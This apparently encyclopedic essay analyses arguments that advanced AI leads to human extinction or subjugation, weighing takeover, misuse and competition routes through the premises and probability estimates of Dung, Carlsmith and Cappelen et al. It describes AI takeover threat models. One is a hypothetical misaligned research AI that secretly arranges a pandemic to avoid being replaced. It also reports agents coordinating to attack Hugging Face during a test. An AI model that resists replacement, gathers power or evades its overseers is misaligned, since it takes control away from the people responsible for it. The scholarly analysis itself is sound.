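# The argument that advanced AI ends in human extinction or subjugation, and whether the danger is the AI or the people who use it

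## What the two arguments claim

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some writers have warned that machines might rule or replace the people who build them. The modern warning concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and has two main versions, which predict the same outcome but differ on its cause. The takeover argument is that AI systems acting on their own goals will disempower or kill humanity. The human-use argument is that the people who direct AI will cause the catastrophe through malice, ambition or recklessness. A further argument, the competition argument, is that economic, military or evolutionary pressure will remove humans from control without anyone intending it.

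Philosophers discuss all of this under the heading of existential risk. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found wide agreement that human extinction counts as an existential risk, but much less agreement about what else does. Most definitions also include outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its potential. Vold and Harris borrow a division of AI risks into accidents (a system behaves in ways nobody intended), misuse, and structural risks (the technology changes political or military conditions for the worse). A machine takeover counts as an accident under this division because nobody meant the machine to have the goal it has.

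### The terms

An AI system is a computer program that produces text, predictions, decisions or actions that used to require human thought. Most current systems are neural networks, which engineers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules themselves. As a result, engineers cannot tell what a network will do in a new situation just by reading its code. A narrow system, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, excels only at particular tasks, while a general system applies the same abilities to many kinds of task.

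Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a quantity that can grow in this way. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models is plainly more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that models pass the human level at some point. This answers the objection to the word "intelligence", but Pinker may still dispute the forecast that models will improve that far.

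An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and adjusts them as circumstances change. A chatbot that answers one question about a software bug is hardly an agent, but the same model is one when it can access the code, run the program, read the error message and keep trying repairs until the error disappears. "Goal" here doesn't imply feelings or an inner life. A wielder is a person, group or state that directs an AI system towards its own ends. A system can be an agent and have a wielder at the same time.

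An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers meant it to have, and misaligned if it doesn't. Calling a system aligned doesn't mean those goals are good, so a perfectly aligned system can be a murder weapon if its designers want to murder people.

Disempowerment is a permanent condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. One form is extinction, and another is subjugation, in which humans survive but are controlled by AI systems or by a few people who command them. Because disempowerment is permanent, a dictatorship that falls after thirty years does not count. A plague that kills a third of humanity is a global catastrophe but not extinction. Vold and Harris also distinguish direct extinction, in which something kills everyone, from indirect extinction, in which a disaster ruins the conditions people live on and the species dies out over years. They think AI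 is more likely to cause indirect extinction than direct extinction, but that neither is probable.

A forecast can change considerably depending on what counts as extinction. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero", as Shapira reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. But he also sees a 5 per cent chance that all humans will have replaced their biological bodies with silicon ones by then. Anyone who counts that as extinction would read his forecast as 5 per cent.

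### The arguments in brief

The takeover argument starts from the premise that companies are building ever more capable AI and that one of them will sooner or later build superintelligence. Its second premise is that nobody knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its designers intended. A system with other goals would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. It would succeed because it would be far more capable than its opponents, and humans would die or live only as long as it allowed.

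The human-use argument is that AI gives whoever commands it abilities that once required a laboratory full of experts, or an army. Some of the people who get those abilities will be murderous, eager to rule, or careless. One of them will eventually cause a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover, even if every AI system does exactly what its user orders.

Both arguments can involve superintelligence. In the Clearer Thinking episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), the host asks why a system that outperformed all humans at every cognitive task would also create an unprecedented concentration of power for whoever controlled it. People who accept the human-use argument worry about who would control such a system, while those who accept the takeover argument doubt that anyone would.

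An engineered pandemic shows the difference. Suppose a company has put an AI system in charge of a long research project, with a budget, an email account and the authority to hire outside laboratories. During training, the system acquired a goal that nobody at the company intended or noticed. The staff plan to replace it next year, which would end its pursuit of that goal. The system decides to use a disease to kill the staff and everyone else who might interfere. It divides the work among contractors, each of whom sees only a part that looks harmless. Nobody asked the system to cause a pandemic, and nobody knows about it until people fall sick.

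The same disease, contractors and emails could follow from a different beginning. A terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible has obtained an equally capable system that obeys it. The group asks for a plan, receives one, and tells the system to carry it out. The group could stop everything with one message at any moment before the release.

A doctor treating the victims could not tell which of these had happened, but the remedies differ. An AI that did only what the company wanted would never have started the first pandemic. In the second, the AI did what its users wanted, so prevention means an AI that refuses or a group that never gets access to it. A laboratory that checks its orders properly might stop either pandemic. The aftermath differs as well. Terrorists can catch the disease, quarrel or surrender, while the company's system is still running and has a reason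 to go after the survivors if they might interfere with its goal. This matters for extinction in particular, since a direct extinction has to reach everyone.

People who warn about AI often treat the two arguments as one. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI is an existential threat. Niusha Shafiabady said yes, because general-purpose abilities make large-scale misuse more likely and because more capable AI can erode human control. Evidence for one of these reasons is not necessarily evidence for the other.

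### What "leads logically to" can mean

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, this argument is valid: every superintelligence kills its makers; some company will build a superintelligence; so some company's staff will die. It would still be valid if "kills" were changed to "enriches" and "die" to "become richer", so validity alone is no reason to prefer either version.

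The claim that advanced AI "leads logically to" extinction can mean two things. It can mean that extinction follows validly from some set of premises, which is easy to show because anyone can make an argument valid by adding premises until the gaps close. It can also mean that extinction is certain, which requires premises that are themselves certain. A chain of plausible steps does not establish this. If a valid argument has five premises, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. For that chance to reach 99.9 per cent, each premise would need a probability of about 99.98 per cent. The conclusion could also come true in some other way, so these products are lower bounds on its probability rather than estimates of it.

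The conclusions also vary in strength. The weakest is that catastrophe is *possible*. Vold and Harris set out a version of the takeover argument in numbered premises, and it concludes only that "It is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity." The one-sentence statement that scientists and technology executives signed in 2023, quoted in MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), also belongs in this category. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and gives no probability. It also does not specify whether machines or people would be responsible, so a believer in either argument could sign it.

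A stronger claim is that catastrophe is *likely*. Shapira (2026) defends it in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, arguing that godlike AI is coming soon, that its builders will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would bring about a lethal equilibrium. Most of the alarming estimates in circulation are too low to support this claim. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives extinction a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three decades, according to Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. That is a terrible risk, but taken literally it means that extinction will probably not happen. Showing that catastrophe is likely requires separate evidence from showing that it is possible. The research institute RAND examined what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity, such as means of acting in the physical world and the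 ability to operate without human support. It cautioned that even having one of these capabilities would not make extinction likely, according to Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος;*.

To call catastrophe the *default* is to say that it will happen unless somebody prevents it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whom Vold and Harris quote, wrote in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A default outcome can be unlikely. Dams fail if nobody maintains them, but most stand because engineers do maintain them. Someone who thinks takeover is the default may therefore not worry much about it if they also think the engineers are good.

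Finally, *inevitable* can refer either to the arrival of superintelligence or to the deaths that follow once it exists. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks the first belief as a story that technology "prophets" promote, along with the idea that only they can keep people safe from their creations. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asserts only the second. He calls extinction "a guarantee" if someone builds a general superintelligence, according to Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026), but he has also said that "The only way to win this game is not to play it", which assumes that people can choose not to build it. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but there is only an even chance that anyone builds it, the overall risk is about one half.

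### From Butler to Kaczynski

On 13 June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, under the pen name Cellarius, sent a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machinery as a new kingdom of life, shaped by its usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. Butler wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world. He expected them to subjugate people but treat them kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He allowed that this need might end if machines could ever reproduce by themselves. The machines in the letter gain supremacy without plotting, as more and more people tend them until people cannot do without them, so Butler is closer to the competition argument than to the takeover argument.

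The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". People now quote the line as a prophecy. The study *Irony with a Point* places it in a passage about intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and reads it as irony at their expense. On either reading, Turing gives only a brief reason in that one sentence and does not explain why the machines would want control or how they would get it.

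Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years, wrote the clearest early passage distinguishing the two dangers. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reproduced the passage at length after finding it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, thought Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, but he still saw some merit in the reasoning.

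Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. People may then let the machines make all their own decisions, or may keep control of them. If people keep control, large systems will be "in the hands of a tiny elite" that no longer needs anybody else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A gentler one might bring down the birth rate until the masses die out, or keep everyone healthy and supplied with hobbies, like domestic animals. Butler also imagined people kept like domestic animals, but with machines as their owners.

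In the other branch, Kaczynski says outright that he does not expect machines to seize power wilfully, which makes it less like the takeover argument than its reputation suggests. He expects people to hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". An explanation of why machines would seek power themselves came only later, from Omohundro and, a few years after him, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

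Joy added a danger that the passage leaves out. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals cause mass destruction, because using them would require only knowledge. He was thinking of a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family with a plague, and he remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician. Since then, the human-use argument has included two kinds of user, the ruling few and the lone killer. They call for opposing policies, because keeping powerful AI away from killers tends to leave it with the few.

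### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that lawmakers, investors and the general public then took up a question researchers had long discussed among themselves, how likely extinction is. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance at 10 per cent within a decade. Writing in Arab News, the international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg answered that technology is morally neutral and that those who invent, introduce and regulate it decide whether it does good or harm. The human-use argument in its purest form rests on this premise. Mekelberg does not fully hold to it, since he also fears that AI "could bypass human judgment altogether",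 which a neutral instrument would not do.

Little of the disagreement concerns recent events, as a debate on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* showed on 17 September. All four guests accepted that in July some 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated during a security test and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, objected to saying that "the AI" had done it. He said that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure had. During the debate he raised his estimate of the probability of extinction from zero to 1 per cent. Infobae reports that he was thinking of human error with chaotic software attached to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own.

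Yampolskiy, who also took part in that debate, faced a more direct opponent in Rumman Chowdhury, a former United States science envoy for AI, on a programme hosted by Matthew Moore. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo was the third guest. The programme's description, which the blog seemorerocks reposted in *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, gives Yampolskiy's estimate as a 99.9 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a century. Tangermann reports in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind* that he had given that figure on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, with his usual condition, "If we create general superintelligences". His estimate is so high because he thinks no one can control such a system indefinitely. It is far from typical, and Tangermann compares it with a survey of 2,778 researchers, just over half of whom gave a 5 per cent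 chance to extinction or other extremely bad outcomes.

Chowdhury calls such predictions unscientific, alarmist and a distraction from the real dangers of AI. Vold and Harris, who take the risk seriously, partly support the first charge. They concede that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and that nobody can verify them empirically, so they decline to give any. Yampolskiy's figure of 99.9 per cent therefore reflects his confidence in his own argument rather than an observed frequency, and the same is true of a confident estimate of zero.

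She also maintains that technology companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility. If they do, that is a reason to distrust the companies, but it does not affect whether the premises of the takeover argument are true. Her claim that AI is still a tool is a more fundamental objection, because the takeover argument requires an AI with goals of its own, and a mere tool has none. But her claim is about current systems, and Yampolskiy's forecast is about one that nobody has built, so they could both be right. They do disagree about whether today's agents can already break out of the digital sandboxes that confine them, and there is now some evidence on that question.

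## The takeover argument, premise by premise

Whether today's agents can escape their sandboxes matters to only some steps of the takeover argument. The philosopher Leonard Dung, of Ruhr University Bochum, wrote out the steps in 2024 because he thought most warnings about AI were too imprecise for critics to challenge properly. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

### Dung's five premises

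1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI by 2100, somebody will build it by then.
3. If somebody builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
5. If misaligned AI with this capability tries to disempower humanity, humanity will be disempowered by 2100.

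The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Dung thinks AI could satisfy the first premise without being superintelligent, by surpassing people in the fields that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. A company with enough computing power to train such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, which, unlike a human army, would not need sleep. He expects larger versions of current models to reach this level, and he cites a projection that the computation available for training the largest models will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He concedes that a nuclear war could prevent this, and tells readers to lower their confidence according to how likely they think that is.

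The second premise rests on the profit motive, military rivalry and the spread of know-how. Because hardware gets cheaper and ideas spread, many companies and states will be able to build such a system a few years after the first company can.

That spread also supports the premise about misalignment, which requires only *some* of the systems to be misaligned. The premise is false only if every builder gives its system the right goals and ensures that it keeps them in situations that didn't occur in training. Each builder also has to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody can correct a system that has already taken over. Dung then argues that a misaligned system would try to take over because control over humans helps with almost any goal.

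The last premise, that an AI capable of disempowering humanity will succeed if it tries, is true almost by definition. Dung calls an AI capable of this only if an attempt would succeed. Magnus Carlsen is likewise capable of beating Dung at chess because he would win if he tried, even though he might lose on purpose. Only the timing is uncertain, since an AI might start in 2099 and finish in 2101.

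The definition shifts the difficulty to the first premise. To accept that premise, a reader has to believe both that AI will overtake human scientists by 2100 and that it would beat every government, army and rival AI that stood in its way. Dung considers a weaker sense of "capable", in which the AI needs only a fair chance of winning. That would make the first premise much easier to accept, but the last premise would then need its own evidence. He prefers the strong sense because he wants to conclude that AI *will* disempower humanity, not that it might.

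### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) asks separately whether an AI that tried to take over would succeed. The report concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

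| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage (say, over a trillion dollars' worth) | 65% | 14% |
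| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. AI progress since 2022 bears mostly on the first two rows, and setting both to 100 per cent raises the result to only about 10 per cent. The two rows at 40 per cent matter more. Raising both to 90 per cent, on the view that alignment is very hard and human resistance hopeless, would give 26 per cent with nothing else changed. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for every row, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

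Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, distrusts this way of calculating. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, because any prediction will look very unlikely if it is split into enough stages and each is given a modest probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, supposed a 50 per cent chance at each, and got about 2 per cent. Trump went on to win. Part of the problem is that a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his odds for the last two should be higher.

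Carlsmith responds to this worry in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of the report. He accepts that splitting a claim into premises is risky, but thinks that refusing to split it is risky too, because that can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and a three-premise version again came to about 5 per cent. He admits that this is weak reassurance, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, adding a precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

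### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think 5 per cent is far too low. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how AI systems are made. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody chooses or understands the motives that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes yet produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. They argue that a trained AI would likewise want strange things that happened to accompany success in training, and that healthy, free human beings are very unlikely to be the most efficient way of getting those things. A superintelligence would therefore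 have a use for the Earth's matter and energy but not for its people.

They expect the AI to win but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves. They also think engineers would get only one try, because methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system able to kill everyone.

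Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain only that superintelligence, if it were built, would be misaligned, would act against humanity and would succeed. They campaign for an international ban on building it, which would be pointless if Dung's second premise were beyond doubt. To be 95 per cent sure of all three claims together, a person needs to be about 98 per cent sure of each. The comparison with evolution is weak support for that much confidence. It shows that a training process can produce wants that don't match what it rewarded, but it is a single case, and nobody inspected the results of evolution partway through, as engineers do with AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers cannot read a model's motives well enough for inspection to help. How well engineers can read them is an empirical question, and the answer may change.

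### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity might survive advanced AI. Their version of the argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false. Cappelen and his colleagues see two ways each could be false.

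AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If it does become that powerful, it may still not destroy humanity, either because its goals give it no reason to ("alignment") or because people reliably detect and disable any system that does have a reason ("oversight"). These four barriers are like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in that each has holes but disaster happens only if all four fail.

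Cappelen and colleagues see problems with each. They argue against the technical plateau on the grounds that AI may soon help design better AI, and that even systems of roughly human intelligence might be dangerous enough. A ban would need every country that stands to gain by cheating to agree to it. Alignment is difficult because scarce resources and humans' intention to keep AI under control both put AI's goals in conflict with human goals.

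Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends heavily on the length of time they consider. They look at the next few thousand years, whereas Dung stops at 2100 and Carlsmith at 2070. Suppose oversight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally in any given year. Humanity would then have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving three thousand years. These figures assume that the yearly risk never falls, but AI might well help people make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards against them, and that developers who have a safe system tend to give up some of that safety to make it more powerful. Both could easily happen for a few decades, but it is harder to be confident that they would continue for millennia.

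Each story also favours a different policy, and two of the policies conflict. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If a ban is the best hope, preventing accidents can make one less likely, and Cappelen and colleagues want campaigners to be ready to use an accident when one happens. They have since clarified that they don't recommend causing any.

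They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails. If each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of working once the others have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is 6.25 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is one in ten thousand. They also imagine an "alignment fan" who gives a 10 per cent chance to a technical plateau, 20 to a ban, 50 to alignment and 40 to oversight, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6 per cent.

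The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in their chances of *survival*, which are about 34 per cent and 99.99 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 per cent. They point out that even someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of a plateau of one kind or the other has to be 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

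### How the framing changes the answer

The survival stories are largely denials of Dung's premises, and Cappelen and colleagues note that anyone can make a survival story by denying one of them. Giving a premise a probability of 90 per cent is the same as giving its denial 10 per cent, so the probability that four such premises are all true also comes to 66 per cent.

People nevertheless reach different overall probabilities, partly because they tend to give moderate numbers to whatever they are asked about. A reader who finds each of Dung's five premises very likely, at 90 per cent, gets 59 per cent overall, while one who finds each merely probable, at 70 per cent, gets 17 per cent. Someone with no idea might say 50 per cent every time, which gives 3 per cent with Dung's five premises, 6 per cent with four survival stories, and 25 per cent with the two-premise argument, though their knowledge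 of AI is the same in each case.

Which view seems speculative also depends on how the question is asked. Cappelen and colleagues observe that people who are given a story of humanity's destruction naturally complain that it is speculative, but when asked how humanity will survive, they find their own answer speculative too. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on those who expect survival. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, a commentary on their paper, Dung (2025) reaches the fairer conclusion that neither side may treat its own view as the default.

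A more serious problem is that the steps may depend on one another. Multiplying them is valid only if each number is the chance of that step *given* the earlier ones, and it is easy to judge each step by itself instead. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy or hard to keep safe, and that each of the four survival stories has a 90 per cent chance of working in the easy case and a 10 per cent chance in the hard case. Each story then has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, and multiplying those chances gives a 6.25 per cent chance that all four fail. The true figure is about 33 per cent, because in the hard case there is about a 66 per cent chance that all four fail.

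Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that oversight depends on alignment in this way. He expects that the best way to watch powerful AI will be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He starts by giving every story a 50 per cent chance. If alignment has failed, he cuts the chance of oversight to 25 per cent, which raises the probability of destruction from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. He calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is 50 per cent. When he also counts a research ban as a method of oversight that has already failed, the figure becomes 10.4 per cent. The direction of the change is more convincing than the precise numbers, which mean little because they come from dividing probability evenly among however many methods he lists, a principle he admits is controversial.

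Attempting one story can also undermine another. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to a ban and that funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have to control it with outdated methods. Such dependence can also help humanity. If AI systems do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, as in Carlsmith's fourth row, governments may be alarmed enough to prevent anything worse.

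### Lower and upper bounds

Dung regards the product of his five premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the chance of disempowerment, even if the conditional probabilities are right. His main reason is that people might disempower humanity deliberately. If small groups can someday build AI capable of this, one of them may order it to kill everyone or seize power, and the AI could do so while perfectly aligned with its designers. That possibility belongs to the human-use argument, and its probability must be added to his product. Carlsmith also treats his total as a lower bound. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break one of his assumptions.

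The survival stories err in the other direction, because multiplying their chances of failure counts every future missing from the list as a disaster. Dung therefore calls the result an upper bound. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to the present, in which no single person has been able to destroy humanity and the people who want to do so find it hard to cooperate.

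The example also creates a problem for his own five premises, though he doesn't mention it. Having many builders makes the third premise more probable but the first less so. He relies on the number of builders to show that at least one system will be misaligned. But more builders also mean more rival systems, and an AI that could defeat humanity if it had no rivals may not be able to defeat humanity and a thousand other AIs. It would then not be "capable" on his strong definition.

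In their answer to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the missing story as a fifth way to survive and agree that their method gives an upper bound. They offer a simple model to support the fifth story. If a single superintelligence has a given chance of being aligned, roughly that share of a large population of them will be aligned. If the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will secure about that share of the world's resources for humanity. A guaranteed half of the resources is better for humanity than an even chance of getting all or none of them. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might still find humans easy to kill, and the aligned ones might be weaker because their makers gave up some capability for safety.

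They doubt that much else is missing. Someone predicting whether a friend will come to a party, they argue, can list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, and will rarely go far wrong by ignoring the rest. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know the usual reasons from seeing thousands of guests fail to turn up, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. Grossi shows that one unknown survival story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the probability of destruction from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent, and four such stories would bring it below 0.4 per cent.

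Dung suggests using both methods and checking them against each other. Suppose a reader gives each of Dung's premises a probability of 70 per cent and each survival story 50 per cent. The premises then give a lower bound of 17 per cent for the risk, and the survival stories give an upper bound of 6 per cent. A lower bound cannot be higher than an upper bound, so the reader has made a mistake somewhere. Before correcting it, they should check that both calculations concern the same outcome. Dung's definition of disempowerment includes a future in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives, while Cappelen and colleagues exclude that future from the outcome they consider.

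Rory Svarc, of the consultancy Arb Research, attacks the case against alignment in *Defending Alignment*. He points out that conflict does not entail destruction. States have long-term goals, favour some people over others and quarrel constantly, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will wipe out humanity. Showing that they might would require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the minds of the people who control them. Svarc finds no such mechanism in the paper he criticises, and he adds that wanting some power is not the same as wanting it whatever the consequences.

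Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because each can hurt the others, while humans may have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They also say they meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. This makes their position easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. If alignment has an 85 per cent chance of success and each of the other three stories has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of destruction is about 2 per cent, well under the 5 per cent they call significant.

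Kate Vredenburgh suggested that people might survive in lasting misery. Cappelen and colleagues think this less likely than extinction, because an AI that took resources from humans until they could barely live would have the same reason to take the rest. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred proposed that workers angry about automation could win a ban on further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the Luddites only delayed the textile machines, although a New Jersey law that began with fears for pump attendants' jobs still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that discontented American workers have little influence over policy in China.

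### When one premise does the work

A contributor to an online forum on effective altruism reduced the argument to three premises: somebody will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, achieving those goals would mean human extinction, and the systems will be able to achieve them. Assuming that transformative AI arrives, the writer gave the premises probabilities of 98, 7 and 83 per cent respectively, which multiply to about 6 per cent, but warned readers not to take the figures seriously.

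By these estimates, almost the whole disagreement between this writer and Yudkowsky concerns the middle premise, about what the systems would want. If the writer became certain that such systems would be built and could get what they wanted, the total would rise only to 7 per cent. If the middle premise instead went from 7 to 50 per cent, the total would be 41 per cent. The writer expects AI that learns from human text to pick up human ways of planning and judging, and doubts that training produces anything like a random goal. One respondent imagined octopuses bred and trained to predict what people write on the internet. The respondent said they would become far more human than wild octopuses, but it would still be alarming if they grew cleverer than people and took over important jobs.

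Carlsmith's table has no premise as low as 7 per cent, so his doubts are spread more evenly across the argument. Two people can therefore both estimate the overall risk at about 5 per cent and still disagree widely about the premises. Proof that superhuman systems would have lethal goals would raise the forum writer's estimate from 6 to 81 per cent. The same proof would raise Carlsmith's to only about 20 per cent, even if it made him certain of his third and fourth premises.

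### Expert estimates

Experts give very different estimates. Hubinger's 10 per cent is for the next decade, while Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is for the next three decades. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into Carlsmith's framework before seeing Carlsmith's, and got 3 per cent by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

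Some of the spread comes from differences in the question. *Non loss of control AGI related catastrophes* uses forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to estimate a 17 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It then divides this by a 65 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, arrives by 2070. The result is a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, assuming that AGI arriving later would cause none.

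In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction risk from AI. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but describing a cause seems to have doubled the estimate.

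In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI should not guide policy because they have no sound basis. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never wiped out a species, and different analogies give different answers. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid with the laws of motion, but no comparable theory describes how AI and society will develop. That leaves the forecaster's judgment. Forecasters can show that their judgment is good on questions that come up often, such as elections, but nobody has a record on events that happen once or never, including people who know how to train neural networks.

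This is a strong objection to the figures. Dividing the problem into premises was supposed to make people's guesses more disciplined, yet *Non loss of control AGI related catastrophes* reports that reviewers who all used Carlsmith's framework gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of about a million. But the objection does not apply to the premises themselves, some of which researchers can investigate without forecasting anything, for example by giving an AI system a task, putting an obstacle in its way and watching what it does.

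## Do AI systems act on goals of their own?

Experiments of that kind are mainly relevant to the premise that AI systems will act on goals nobody gave them. If AI wants nothing, as the philosopher Michael Huemer holds, the takeover argument fails. This doesn't affect the argument that people will use AI to do harm, because a terrorist or a dictator has his own goals.

"Goals of its own" is ambiguous. It could mean that an AI system uses forbidden means to reach a goal it was given, like a salesman who forges a signature to close a deal his employer wanted. It could also mean that the system has a goal it was never given, which lasts after its task is done, like a salesman who embezzles money to buy the firm. Writers who expect a takeover usually have something like the second case in mind, but most of the evidence so far is about the first.

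### What agency requires

A system needs some degree of agency to have goals. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) divides agency into five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

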